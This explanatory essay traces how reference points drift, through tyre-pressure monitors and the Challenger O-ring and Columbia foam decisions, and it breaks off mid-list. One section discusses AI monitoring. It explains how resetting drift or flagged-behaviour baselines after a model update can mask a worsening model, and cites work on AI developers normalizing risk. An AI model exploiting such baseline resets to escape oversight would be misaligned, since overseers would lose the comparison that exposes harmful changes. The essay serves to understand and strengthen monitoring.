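# Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines: how reference points drift, and whether AI monitoring drifts the same way

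## What is a reference point, and how can one drift?

Normalization of deviance and shifting baseline syndrome both describe how people come to accept a worsened state as normal. The first term comes from organizational sociology, specifically the study of a space shuttle accident, and the second comes from fisheries science. In both, people still compare the present with a standard, but they miss the decline because the standard has moved along with the thing they are watching. Organizations that run AI systems face a similar problem whenever they replace a model and set a new standard of comparison for it.

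A baseline, or reference point, is the state or value with which someone compares a current observation. The difference between the two is the departure. Because almost everything varies, people also need a tolerance, which is how large the departure may be before someone must act. An alarm goes off when the departure exceeds the tolerance.

### Three things that can move

The tyre-pressure light on a car's dashboard is a simple example. Carmakers print a recommended cold pressure on a placard beside the driver's door, and this is the baseline. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), requires the light to come on within 20 minutes once any tyre has fallen to 25 percent below that pressure, or to a fixed minimum for that type of tyre if the minimum is higher. The 25 percent is the tolerance. If the placard gives 32 psi (pounds per square inch), the light comes on at 24.

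Suppose a tyre leaks down to 23 psi and the light comes on. The driver can put it out by pumping up the tyre, which returns the system to the baseline. On many cars the driver can also press a reset button, which lowers the baseline to the tyre's current pressure. Or the carmaker can loosen the threshold from 25 to 30 percent, which widens the tolerance. The figures below assume that after a reset the car applies the 25 percent threshold to whatever pressure it has stored.

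| What happens | Baseline (psi) | Tolerance | Light comes on at (psi) | Tyre now at (psi) | Shortfall from placard | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tyre leaks | 32 | 25% | 24 | 23 | 28% | On |
| The driver inflates it | 32 | 25% | 24 | 32 | 0% | Off |
| The driver presses reset | 23 | 25% | 17.25 | 23 | 28% | Off |
| The carmaker loosens the threshold | 32 | 30% | 22.4 | 23 | 28% | Off |

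The last three rows look identical to the driver, though only one involves adding air. The warning light can also stay off without any intervention when a tyre is underinflated. A tyre at 25 psi is 22 percent below the correct pressure but has not yet triggered the light. For this reason, NHTSA requires carmakers to state in the manual that the driver is responsible for maintaining correct pressure even before the light comes on.

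Carmakers know about the reset problem. Kia's *TPMS reset procedure*, a page of the owner's manual, explains that a reset stores the current pressure as the standard. It warns that resetting without first adjusting the tyres can leave the light off even when they are significantly under-inflated. Mazda's *Tyre Pressure Monitoring System (Some Models)* gives much the same warning. It adds that when the light comes on without a puncture, all four tyres may have lost pressure naturally, which is probably when pressing the button feels most harmless.

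Tolerances can widen less visibly when the test loosens and the rule stays the same. The US rule required a warning light to come on when a tyre was 25 percent under-inflated, but the test procedure once had testers let the tyre down a further 2 psi to make testing easier. Several petitioners objected that a system could then pass while detecting under-inflation only at 30 percent or more. On a 32-psi tyre, for example, the light was due at 24 psi, but the test went down to 22 psi, which is 31 percent under-inflated. NHTSA (2005) cut the allowance to 1 psi.

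Re-baselining means replacing the baseline with a newer one, and much of it is proper. Kia tells owners to reset the baseline after replacing or rotating tyres and after replacing the suspension. It warns that failing to reset when the manual calls for it risks the same faults as resetting wrongly, which are false alarms or no warning light when the tyres are soft. A reset is sound when the driver first inflates the tyres to the placard pressure, because this ties the new baseline to a figure that a leak cannot change.

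The placard serves as an original baseline, the first approved reference, which stays unchanged for comparison even after a current baseline has replaced it. Its figure is for tyres of a particular size, so the manual text that NHTSA prescribes tells owners who have fitted another size to find out the proper pressure for those tyres.

Baseline creep occurs when a baseline moves in a harmful direction through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. A driver who resets the tyre-pressure monitor at 28 psi and again some months later at 25 has never seen the warning light come on, and now will not see it until the tyre is 41 percent below the placard. In environmental assessment, *When projects change after assessment* describes a "creeping baseline", which is more likely when assessors judge an amendment to an approved project than when they judge an original project, because their frame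 of reference shifts and narrows.

### Two accounts of drift

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization slowly comes to treat departures from its own expectations as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan had been looking for an organization that broke its rules, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. The departures at NASA were damage to the shuttle's booster rockets. Vaughan wrote in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that successive launch decisions "expanded the amount of technical deviation that was acceptable", which means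 that NASA mainly changed how much damage it tolerated. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven people, the investigators' report echoed Vaughan's findings.

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, described shifting baseline syndrome in a 1995 essay about how biologists assess changes in the abundance of fish. He later explained the idea for general readers in The Solutions Journal, writing that each generation judges change against the world it first becomes aware of and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations. Earlier losses are then no longer counted. The baseline moves as younger people replace older ones, without anyone having to approve the change, and people's tolerance for change from the baseline can stay the same.

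### AI monitoring and model updates

AI monitoring means tracking the inputs, outputs, errors or flagged behaviour of a deployed model, one that people are using. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly as any measurement taken once a system is at least partly in operation. They sort it into six kinds, including monitoring whether the system still works as intended and whether it is secure against attack and misuse. They argue that tests before release are not enough, because developers mostly run them in controlled settings and the same model can respond differently to the same input.

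*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a case from a Renault factory, where a model uses photographs of welds to classify each weld as compliant or not. A monitor runs alongside the model and checks whether the photographs are too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to be reliable. The engineers set the monitor's limits by altering test images and finding the points beyond which the model's score dropped sharply. An independent French laboratory then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the fault, it caught between 90 and 100 percent of the images with substantial degradation, and between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false.

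Other monitors track a model's score. *ChequeMark* (2026), a design for detecting fraud in business bank deposits, scores its model on how well it picks out rare fraudulent deposits without raising false alarms. It proposes an alert when the 30-day average of that score falls more than 5 percent below its baseline. This rule includes both a baseline and a tolerance, as in the car example.

A monitor can also compare whole patterns of data. *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025), a design for a tool that builds and maintains models, uses the population stability index. The tool sorts observations into bins and works out what share falls in each bin, once for a reference dataset ($r$) and once for current data ($c$). For each bin it multiplies the difference between the two shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio, and then it adds up the results:

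$$\text{index} = \sum_{\text{bins}} (c - r)\,\ln(c/r)$$

The index is zero when the patterns are identical, and the tool flags the model for retraining when the index exceeds a threshold, typically 0.25. For example, if the reference data has equal numbers of short and long requests and the share of short requests later rises to 70 percent, the index is about 0.17, which is below the threshold. At 75 percent it is about 0.27, and the tool flags the model.

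A model update replaces the deployed model with a changed version. In the experiments of *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), each update trains the model for one more round on the latest batch of labelled data, and the software stores the result as a new version. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes a wider range of updates, from replacing a poorly performing part of a model to discarding the whole model and training from scratch. An update can also restore the old model, as a team does under the scheme in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) if it finds the retrained model harmful. The team resets the drift detector at the same time.

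Whether an old baseline still works after an update depends on how different the new model is. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a neural network that scores the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets. It reports that separately trained copies of the network agree to within a sixth of a point, so a scheduled retrain produces an equivalent model. The old baseline should still work after such a retrain. But the network had earlier replaced a formula behind an unchanged interface, and the firms using the scores did not need to know which of the two produced them. An outside monitor could keep comparing new scores with old ones without learning that the scoring method had changed.

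When the new model does differ, the old baseline can be misleading. The brightness limits at the Renault plant describe where one classifier starts to fail. A successor might work well on darker photographs and fail on bright ones. In that case, keeping the old limits out of caution would raise alarms over images the new model classifies correctly and pass images it gets wrong.

In the request example, suppose the team retrains when short requests stand at 70 percent and adopts that traffic as the new reference. When the share later reaches 75 percent, the index is about 0.01, where the old reference would have given 0.27. The lower figure correctly indicates that today's requests resemble those the current model learned from, but it badly understates how far the traffic has moved since launch. The team also needs the old reference to measure that change.

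The harm from resetting a baseline can be harder to see when the baseline is a rate of flagged behaviour. An assistant's replies might trip a safety filter 20 times in every 10,000 before an update and 28 times after it. The new model may be behaving worse, or it may just write longer replies, which give the filter more to catch. If the team resets the baseline to 28 before anyone has explained the rise, the alarm will compare every later week with 28, and the team will lose the comparison with 20 that would have exposed a bad change.

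Looking at one reset at a time will rarely show whether it is justified or part of baseline creep, since creep consists of steps that seemed fine to the people who took them. Vaughan found that each of NASA's decisions had looked logical and uncontroversial when the engineers and managers made it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are already drifting in this way, with each generation of systems released without catastrophe expanding "the implicit safety baseline for the next". Its historical evidence is three heavily investigated disasters, including Challenger, which it says establish how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure. This evidence is a good reason to examine how AI companies reset their monitoring, but it does not make any particular reset a case of drift, and some will be ordinary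 maintenance.

A driver who is unsure can read the placard, but people who run AI systems often have no such fixed reference. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. A team could check a new model directly against verified correct answers, but these are often late or expensive, and sometimes they do not exist.

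## How did O-ring damage come to be accepted before the Challenger launch?

NASA and its contractor began with a baseline of zero damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that neither had expected hot gas even to touch the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. That baseline shifted gradually over four years of flight reviews, and by the end of 1985 managers were passing burned seals as "within experience base".

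### The joint and its two rings

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters attached to its external tank. Morton Thiokol in Utah built the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each motor case was a stack of steel segments. At each field joint, where two segments met, a tongue (the tang) on the rim of one segment fitted into a slot (the clevis) on the rim of the next. Another joint attached the nozzle to the case.

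Two O-rings, thin loops of rubber, ran around each joint and sealed the gap between the metal parts. Putty lay between the rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the putty outward, and the compressed air ahead of it would force the primary O-ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would force the secondary ring into the gap in the same way.

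Thiokol had adapted the joint design from the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket. Titan had one O-ring per joint, behind tightly fitting insulation that took most of the pressure. Thiokol used two rings, which had to hold the full pressure with only putty in front of them. NASA's selection board praised the second ring in 1973, partly because ground crews could cheaply check a joint for leaks by pumping gas between the rings.

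### From the first tests to the first waiver

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint's tang and clevis bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint tighter. This "joint rotation" reduced the compression on the O-rings, and the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal.

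Thiokol's engineers doubted that the effect would matter much in flight, but Marshall's engineers disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He later drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed. The last, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either of these two memos. Ray also took the test data to an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff suggested a different type of seal. Thiokol did fit larger rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the joint), and in September 1980 a NASA committee found the motor's certification satisfactory.

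NASA graded every shuttle part by what would happen if it failed. In November 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R. The 1 meant complete failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and the R meant the part had a backup. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

An O-ring was first damaged in flight on the shuttle's second mission, STS-2, on 12 November 1981. Hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint, the deepest erosion in any field joint before Challenger's last flight. NASA held a series of Flight Readiness Reviews before each launch, starting with the contractor and ending at headquarters. Nobody raised the burned ring at any of the reviews for the third mission, and Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system.

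After new tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that joint rotation could disable the secondary ring. On 17 December they changed the joint's criticality rating from 1R to 1, which classified it as a single point of failure. NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver to fly. Headquarters approved it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager who had handled the waiver, told the Commission he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time". Some Thiokol and Marshall documents continued to list the joint as 1R long afterwards.

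### Two rounds of the same cycle

In her 1996 book, Vaughan identified five steps that NASA repeated as the damage continued:

1. Engineers found a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

At the next review, reviewers then used the last accepted result as the standard. The Commission documented this cycle review by review, and two rounds show how it worked.

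Flight 41-B, launched on 3 February 1984, came back with O-ring erosion of 0.040 inches in a field joint and 0.039 inches in a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a record. Thiokol's engineers blamed jets of gas passing through small holes in the putty, and calculated that such a jet could burn no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it still sealed at about three times motor pressure. At the end of March, the headquarters review approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement". It launched on 6 April, and a nozzle ring eroded by 0.034 inches, well below the calculated limit.

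The tolerance for O-ring damage had gone from zero to 0.090 inches, and a successful flight seemed to confirm the new limit. The deepest cut the engineers had tested was about 5 percent deeper than the deepest burn they predicted. Later tests included cuts up to 0.125 inches deep.

The second round began with flight 51-C on 24 January 1985. Its O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest of any launch so far. The deepest erosion in a field joint was 0.038 inches, slightly less than on 41-B, but gas had also blown past the primary rings before they sealed. In one joint, soot had blackened the grease behind the ring nearly a third of the way round, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, thought this much more serious. He explained that a jet burns a ring that has already sealed, but gas blowing past creates "a race" between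 the ring sealing and the gas wearing it away.

A week after the launch, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, sent an urgent message asking for the next review to include a full history of O-ring erosion. Thiokol supplied one, and for the first time told a flight review that cold made blow-by more likely. It also found the damage consistent with earlier erosion data, and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy briefed headquarters on 21 February, using a chart that listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the 41-C review as its authority. NASA then cancelled the mission under review because of payload problems, but flew its hardware on 29 April as flight 51-B.

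Mulloy's chart cited the 41-C review, using the previous year's decision as the standard. That standard covered how deeply a jet could cut a ring, and by that measure the cold flight looked no worse than 41-B. It set no limit on how late a ring could seal. The chart's other reason was redundancy, but NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup two years earlier.

### A constraint that did not stop launches

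Thiokol took apart one of 51-B's nozzle joints on 25 June 1985. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had burned 0.171 inches into it and 0.032 inches into the secondary ring. The primary ring's erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, which a newer model had since lowered to 0.070.

Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, the shuttle could not fly again until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not occur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

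His explanation was that the damaged joint had passed a faulty leak check. At a test pressure of 100 psi, the putty alone could hold the gas and hide a bad ring. At 200 psi the gas would break through the putty and expose the fault, so Marshall raised the pressure. But the test gas also left holes in the putty that hot gas could follow at ignition. The share of flights with damaged or sooted nozzle rings had risen from 12 to 56 percent when crews raised the nozzle check from 50 to 100 psi, and it reached 88 percent at 200 psi. Engineers at both organizations knew this and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal, a defensible choice that nonetheless made erosion an ordinary result of a shuttle flight.

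The wording in the reviews changed along with the damage. The table shows the deepest erosion the Commission recorded on selected flights and how later reviews treated it.

| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature (°F) | Field-joint erosion (inches) | Nozzle-joint erosion (inches) | Treatment at later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 12 Nov 1981 | 70 | 0.053 | None | Not discussed before the next flight |
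| 41-B | 3 Feb 1984 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D | 30 Aug 1984 | 70 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C | 24 Jan 1985 | 53 | 0.038 | None, but blow-by | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D | 12 Apr 1985 | 67 | None | 0.068 | Not discussed |
| 51-B | 29 Apr 1985 | 75 | None | 0.171 | "Closed" |
| 51-I | 27 Aug 1985 | 76 | None | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A | 30 Oct 1985 | 75 | None, but blow-by | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |

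The 0.075 inches on 61-A exceeded the newer model's maximum but was still within experience, because that now included 51-B. A tolerance defined as "whatever has happened before" widens each time something worse happens and the shuttle returns safely. One Commission member suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had risen with the damage, even when a primary ring failed to seal, and he agreed.

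Some people inside Thiokol saw the problem. In a memo of 31 July 1985, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly told the company's vice president of engineering that it had been a mistake to fly "without fear of failure" while looking for a solution. He warned that people could die if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members soon complained of delays and too little help. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told headquarters that the poor secondary seal in the field joint was the most critical concern, but advised that it was safe to keep flying.

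In December Marshall's director of engineering asked for long-open problems to be closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a request to close the O-ring problem, giving 17 reasons, although the task force was still looking for a fix. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error. Because of it, the constraint did not come up as an open item at Challenger's readiness review.

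### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18°F at the launch site. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls spending the day urging Thiokol's engineering managers to oppose any launch below 53°F. Bench tests from the previous year supported his case. Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then drawn the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

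The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and connected Thiokol in Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. According to testimony to the Commission, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight, which also had the worst blow-by, so even the engineers trying to stop the launch set their limit at the lowest temperature NASA had already accepted.

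Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one.

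Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided to recommend launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they were unable to prove it.

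A fuller look at their own records would have helped. The participants had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and those flights showed no clear pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found heat damage or blow-by on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (These counts match the field joints and leave out the nozzles.)

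Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, decided not to take the argument to the shuttle program's managers in Houston. Mulloy spoke to one of them, Arnold Aldrich, late that night about the weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter settled at his own level because no launch rule had been broken and no new waiver was needed. Challenger launched the next morning with its joints at an estimated 31°F. The Commission traced the loss of the shuttle to failed seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand motor.

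### Vaughan's three causes

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan retraces her three-part explanation of why the cycle went on for so long. She argues that no single part would have been enough.

She calls the first the production of culture. The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share a belief, based on tests and calculations, that the joint was an acceptable risk. Each safe return strengthened that belief. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had helped create the earlier charts that justified flying. According to Vaughan, both Ray and Boisjoly had considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the teleconference. Erosion was also one anomaly among many. In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that the shuttle was still experimental and that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission.

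The second cause, the culture of production, came from outside the group. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of its success, and NASA sped up its launch schedule in response. Vaughan argues that engineers learn during their training and careers to expect tight budgets and deadlines, and to treat compromise as part of the job. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings", which cost little.

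The third cause is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. Most people involved knew that the rings were burning but could not easily see how serious it was. Vaughan describes the warning signs as mixed, weak or routine, and the flight record has examples of each. Two flights without erosion followed the burns on 41-D. Thiokol's engineers partly attributed the damage on 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which seemed unlikely to recur. By late 1985, nozzle erosion was so common that reviewers gave it a single line.

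The review process also removed information about the O-ring problem. After 51-C, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to the Marshall-level review, but the version for headquarters had one page on the problem and did not mention temperature. NASA's outside safety reviewers could not make up for this, because they inspected only occasionally and relied on the agency's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

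Vaughan found the same three causes in the teleconference. The participants were at three sites and could not see people at the other two, and Thiokol muted its line during its private discussion. Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought them all together afterwards to compare accounts. Many learned what had happened at the other sites only when they read Vaughan's draft.

### An accident without rule-breaking?

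The Commission's account suggested a simpler explanation, which Vaughan calls amoral calculation. On this view, managers under schedule pressure knew the launch was dangerous, broke NASA's rules and took the risk. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, about the hazard. Vaughan stopped looking for rule-breaking more than a year into her research, after finding that three of the most controversial apparent violations had complied with NASA's rules.

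The waivers are Vaughan's clearest example. Commission members thought "waiving" a launch constraint meant ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. Commission members also misunderstood the phrase "acceptable risk". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to "Russian roulette" because, he said, officials had lowered their standards each time they got away with it. Vaughan found "acceptable risk" on charts for many other shuttle parts. A 1981 NASA document required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable, so engineers used the phrase to record that they had followed the procedure.

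She also doubts that the people involved were reckless. The booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had previously delayed another launch by two months. Of the 15 working engineers at the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify, which made the split between engineers and managers look clearer than it was.

Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is slightly overstated. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program's managers in Houston, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Marshall's own definition also required grounds to believe that a problem would not occur, whereas Mulloy asked whether the damage would stay within past experience. Vaughan also accuses the Commission of misreporting Ray's 1977 memo as a verdict on the whole design, but the Commission's chapter on the joint's history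 quotes him correctly. These points don't refute her main argument, because they don't show that any manager expected the joint to fail and launched anyway. Boisjoly had a different complaint. He told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets," when she sent him her manuscript.

Popular versions of Vaughan's idea tend to reintroduce rule-breaking. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) credits her with a definition in which "deviant behaviour" becomes normal as people repeat it without disaster. Columbia Magazine describes the deviations at NASA as departures from safety protocols. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, describes a tendency toward secrecy and unwanted test results being "out-and-out dismissed". A reader of these accounts could easily picture staff who skip a checklist, see no harm result and keep skipping it.

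At NASA, though, the deviation was in the O-rings, and staff followed procedure each time they accepted a burned one. Vaughan describes the staff's conduct as "conformity, not deviance".

If staff are ignoring the rules, an organization can enforce them or replace the staff. Vaughan thought neither would have helped much with the O-rings, because new people in the same jobs would have faced the same pressures and worked from the same precedents. She ended her 1996 book by observing that NASA was again short of money and that few of the leaders who had lived through Challenger were still there.

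## Why was falling foam treated as routine before the Columbia accident?

Foam fell off the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights, the shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA had budgeted from the start for replacing damaged heat-shield tiles. By 2003, NASA managers saw foam strikes mainly as a repair job. On 16 January that year, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how foam strikes, which the design rules prohibited, had become ordinary.

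### A rule against debris

The shuttle's External Tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F and liquid oxygen at −297°F. Ice would have formed on a bare tank and could have broken off at launch, so the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, covered it in foam. Most of the foam was an inch or two thick, but workers sculpted thicker pieces by hand around some fittings. Two of these pieces, the bipod ramps, were where struts joined the tank to the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew).

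NASA's original specification prohibited the tank's critical zone from shedding anything before launch or during ascent, except material that normal heating wore away. The designers assumed that only tiny fragments would hit the orbiter, and they required its heat shield to withstand an impact of just 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from a foot up. The shield consisted of fragile tiles, with reinforced carbon-carbon panels along the front edges of the wings.

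The shuttle failed to meet this standard on its first flight, in April 1981, when debris damaged Columbia so badly that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had known about the debris beforehand, they would have had "a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight". In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, then the shuttle program manager, told the Challenger investigators about large pieces of foam hitting an orbiter's underside. He offered the episode as an example of how well the program managed risk.

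The Board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, and inferred from tile damage that foam had fallen on the others too. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

The bipod ramps were a smaller part of the problem but a more dangerous one, because they shed some of the largest pieces. The left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures of it, or about 10 percent. The right ramp lost none on the 66 flights with usable pictures.

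| Flight | Launch date | Foam missing from the left ramp (inches) | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | 18 Jun 1983 | 19 × 12 | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R | 9 Jan 1990 | Edge of a hole up to 28 across | Anomaly, closed with vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50 | 25 Jun 1992 | 26 × 10 | Anomaly, closed as an "accepted flight risk" |
| STS-52 | 22 Oct 1992 | 8 × 4 | None, because nobody noticed |
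| STS-62 | 4 Mar 1994 | 1 × 3 | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | 7 Oct 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 | "Action" for the tank project |
| STS-107 | 16 Jan 2003 | About 6 × 10 × 20 | Anomaly |

### What the labels switched off

In-Flight Anomaly was a formal status that required NASA to fix a problem, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew, before the next launch. After STS-7, managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. Over the next two decades, NASA used several other labels for foam, and each one removed some obligation.

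| Label | Meaning | What NASA could then skip |
|---|---|---|
| In-family | Staff had seen, analyzed and understood the problem before | The joint investigation with contractors that "out-of-family" events required |
| Accepted risk | A known threat that nobody could fully eliminate and that was unlikely to recur | Removing the cause before flying again |
| No safety-of-flight issue | An understood problem that did not threaten the crew or vehicle | Treating the problem as a danger at all |
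| Turnaround issue | Damage that took time to repair between flights | Doing anything about it during the mission |
| Action | A task with a due date | Solving the problem before the next launch |

Foam loss did not fit the first two definitions. It kept happening, so it was likely to recur, and NASA did not understand why the foam came off. Tests after the accident ruled out the mechanisms that engineers had considered a main cause. But the definition of "in-family" could include performance outside the limits if the program approved it. Staff also used the labels loosely. After STS-50, one NASA office called the foam loss an accepted risk, which implies a danger, while another said it was not a safety issue.

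NASA could still spot an unusually bad flight. After STS-87 in November 1997, inspectors counted 308 hits on the orbiter and compared them with 71 similar flights. They classed the damage as out-of-family and traced it partly to a new chemical in the foam. Engineers then tried fixes over nine flights, and managers closed the anomaly when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Board was the level NASA had been used to before. NASA was now judging damage against a typical flight, even though the specification still called for no debris.

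### The STS-112 decision

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, a piece of the left ramp broke away. It hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation.

NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the program had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. A panel chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, declined. Instead, it assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December. The next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The program later moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return, so two shuttles would fly before the project had to explain the loss.

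Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued for flying at the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October. He said that foam had never caused "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed and that experienced people had built it. He also said that the chance of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Board found that the design had changed, and pointed out that Smelser could just as accurately have said that the chance was as high as ever. Smelser offered no analysis of what a piece of ramp foam would do to a wing.

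NASA's headquarters safety office estimated that the foam had a 99 percent chance of staying on. Its staff counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss they knew of, which left out all three earlier losses. They also treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail. One loss among 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which fits their estimate. But NASA knew of four losses, all from the left ramp. Over the roughly 70 flights with usable pictures, that is a loss rate of nearly 6 percent for the left ramp, and including the two losses nobody had noticed would raise it above 8 percent.

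Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the tank project's reasoning, and the reviewers changed "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", acknowledging that foam could do harm. But NASA made no changes to the next two tanks and did not update its hazard report on debris.

Managers also had reasons to hurry. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have kept the space station's crew in orbit past an agreed limit of 180 days. It would also have threatened the launch of Node 2, a section of the station, planned for 19 February 2004. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The Board thought the schedule may have influenced how managers handled the foam, which is plausible.

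Because the STS-112 loss was only an "action", NASA's rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and nobody did.

### Columbia's last flight

The foam hit Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, classed the strike as out-of-family. Under NASA's procedures, the engineers who studied it should have formed a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a link to the program's managers. They formed a Debris Assessment Team instead, and no manager directed their work.

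The team relied on Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris would cut into tiles. Engineers had tested it with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles themselves. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tiles' stronger bottom layer.

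For the carbon panels on the wing's edge, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted a hole if debris struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that it could strike at up to 21 degrees without breaking through. They had no test to support this limit, which matched the angle in their scenario.

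The engineers knew that their analysis was uncertain, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA staff and contractors made three separate requests:

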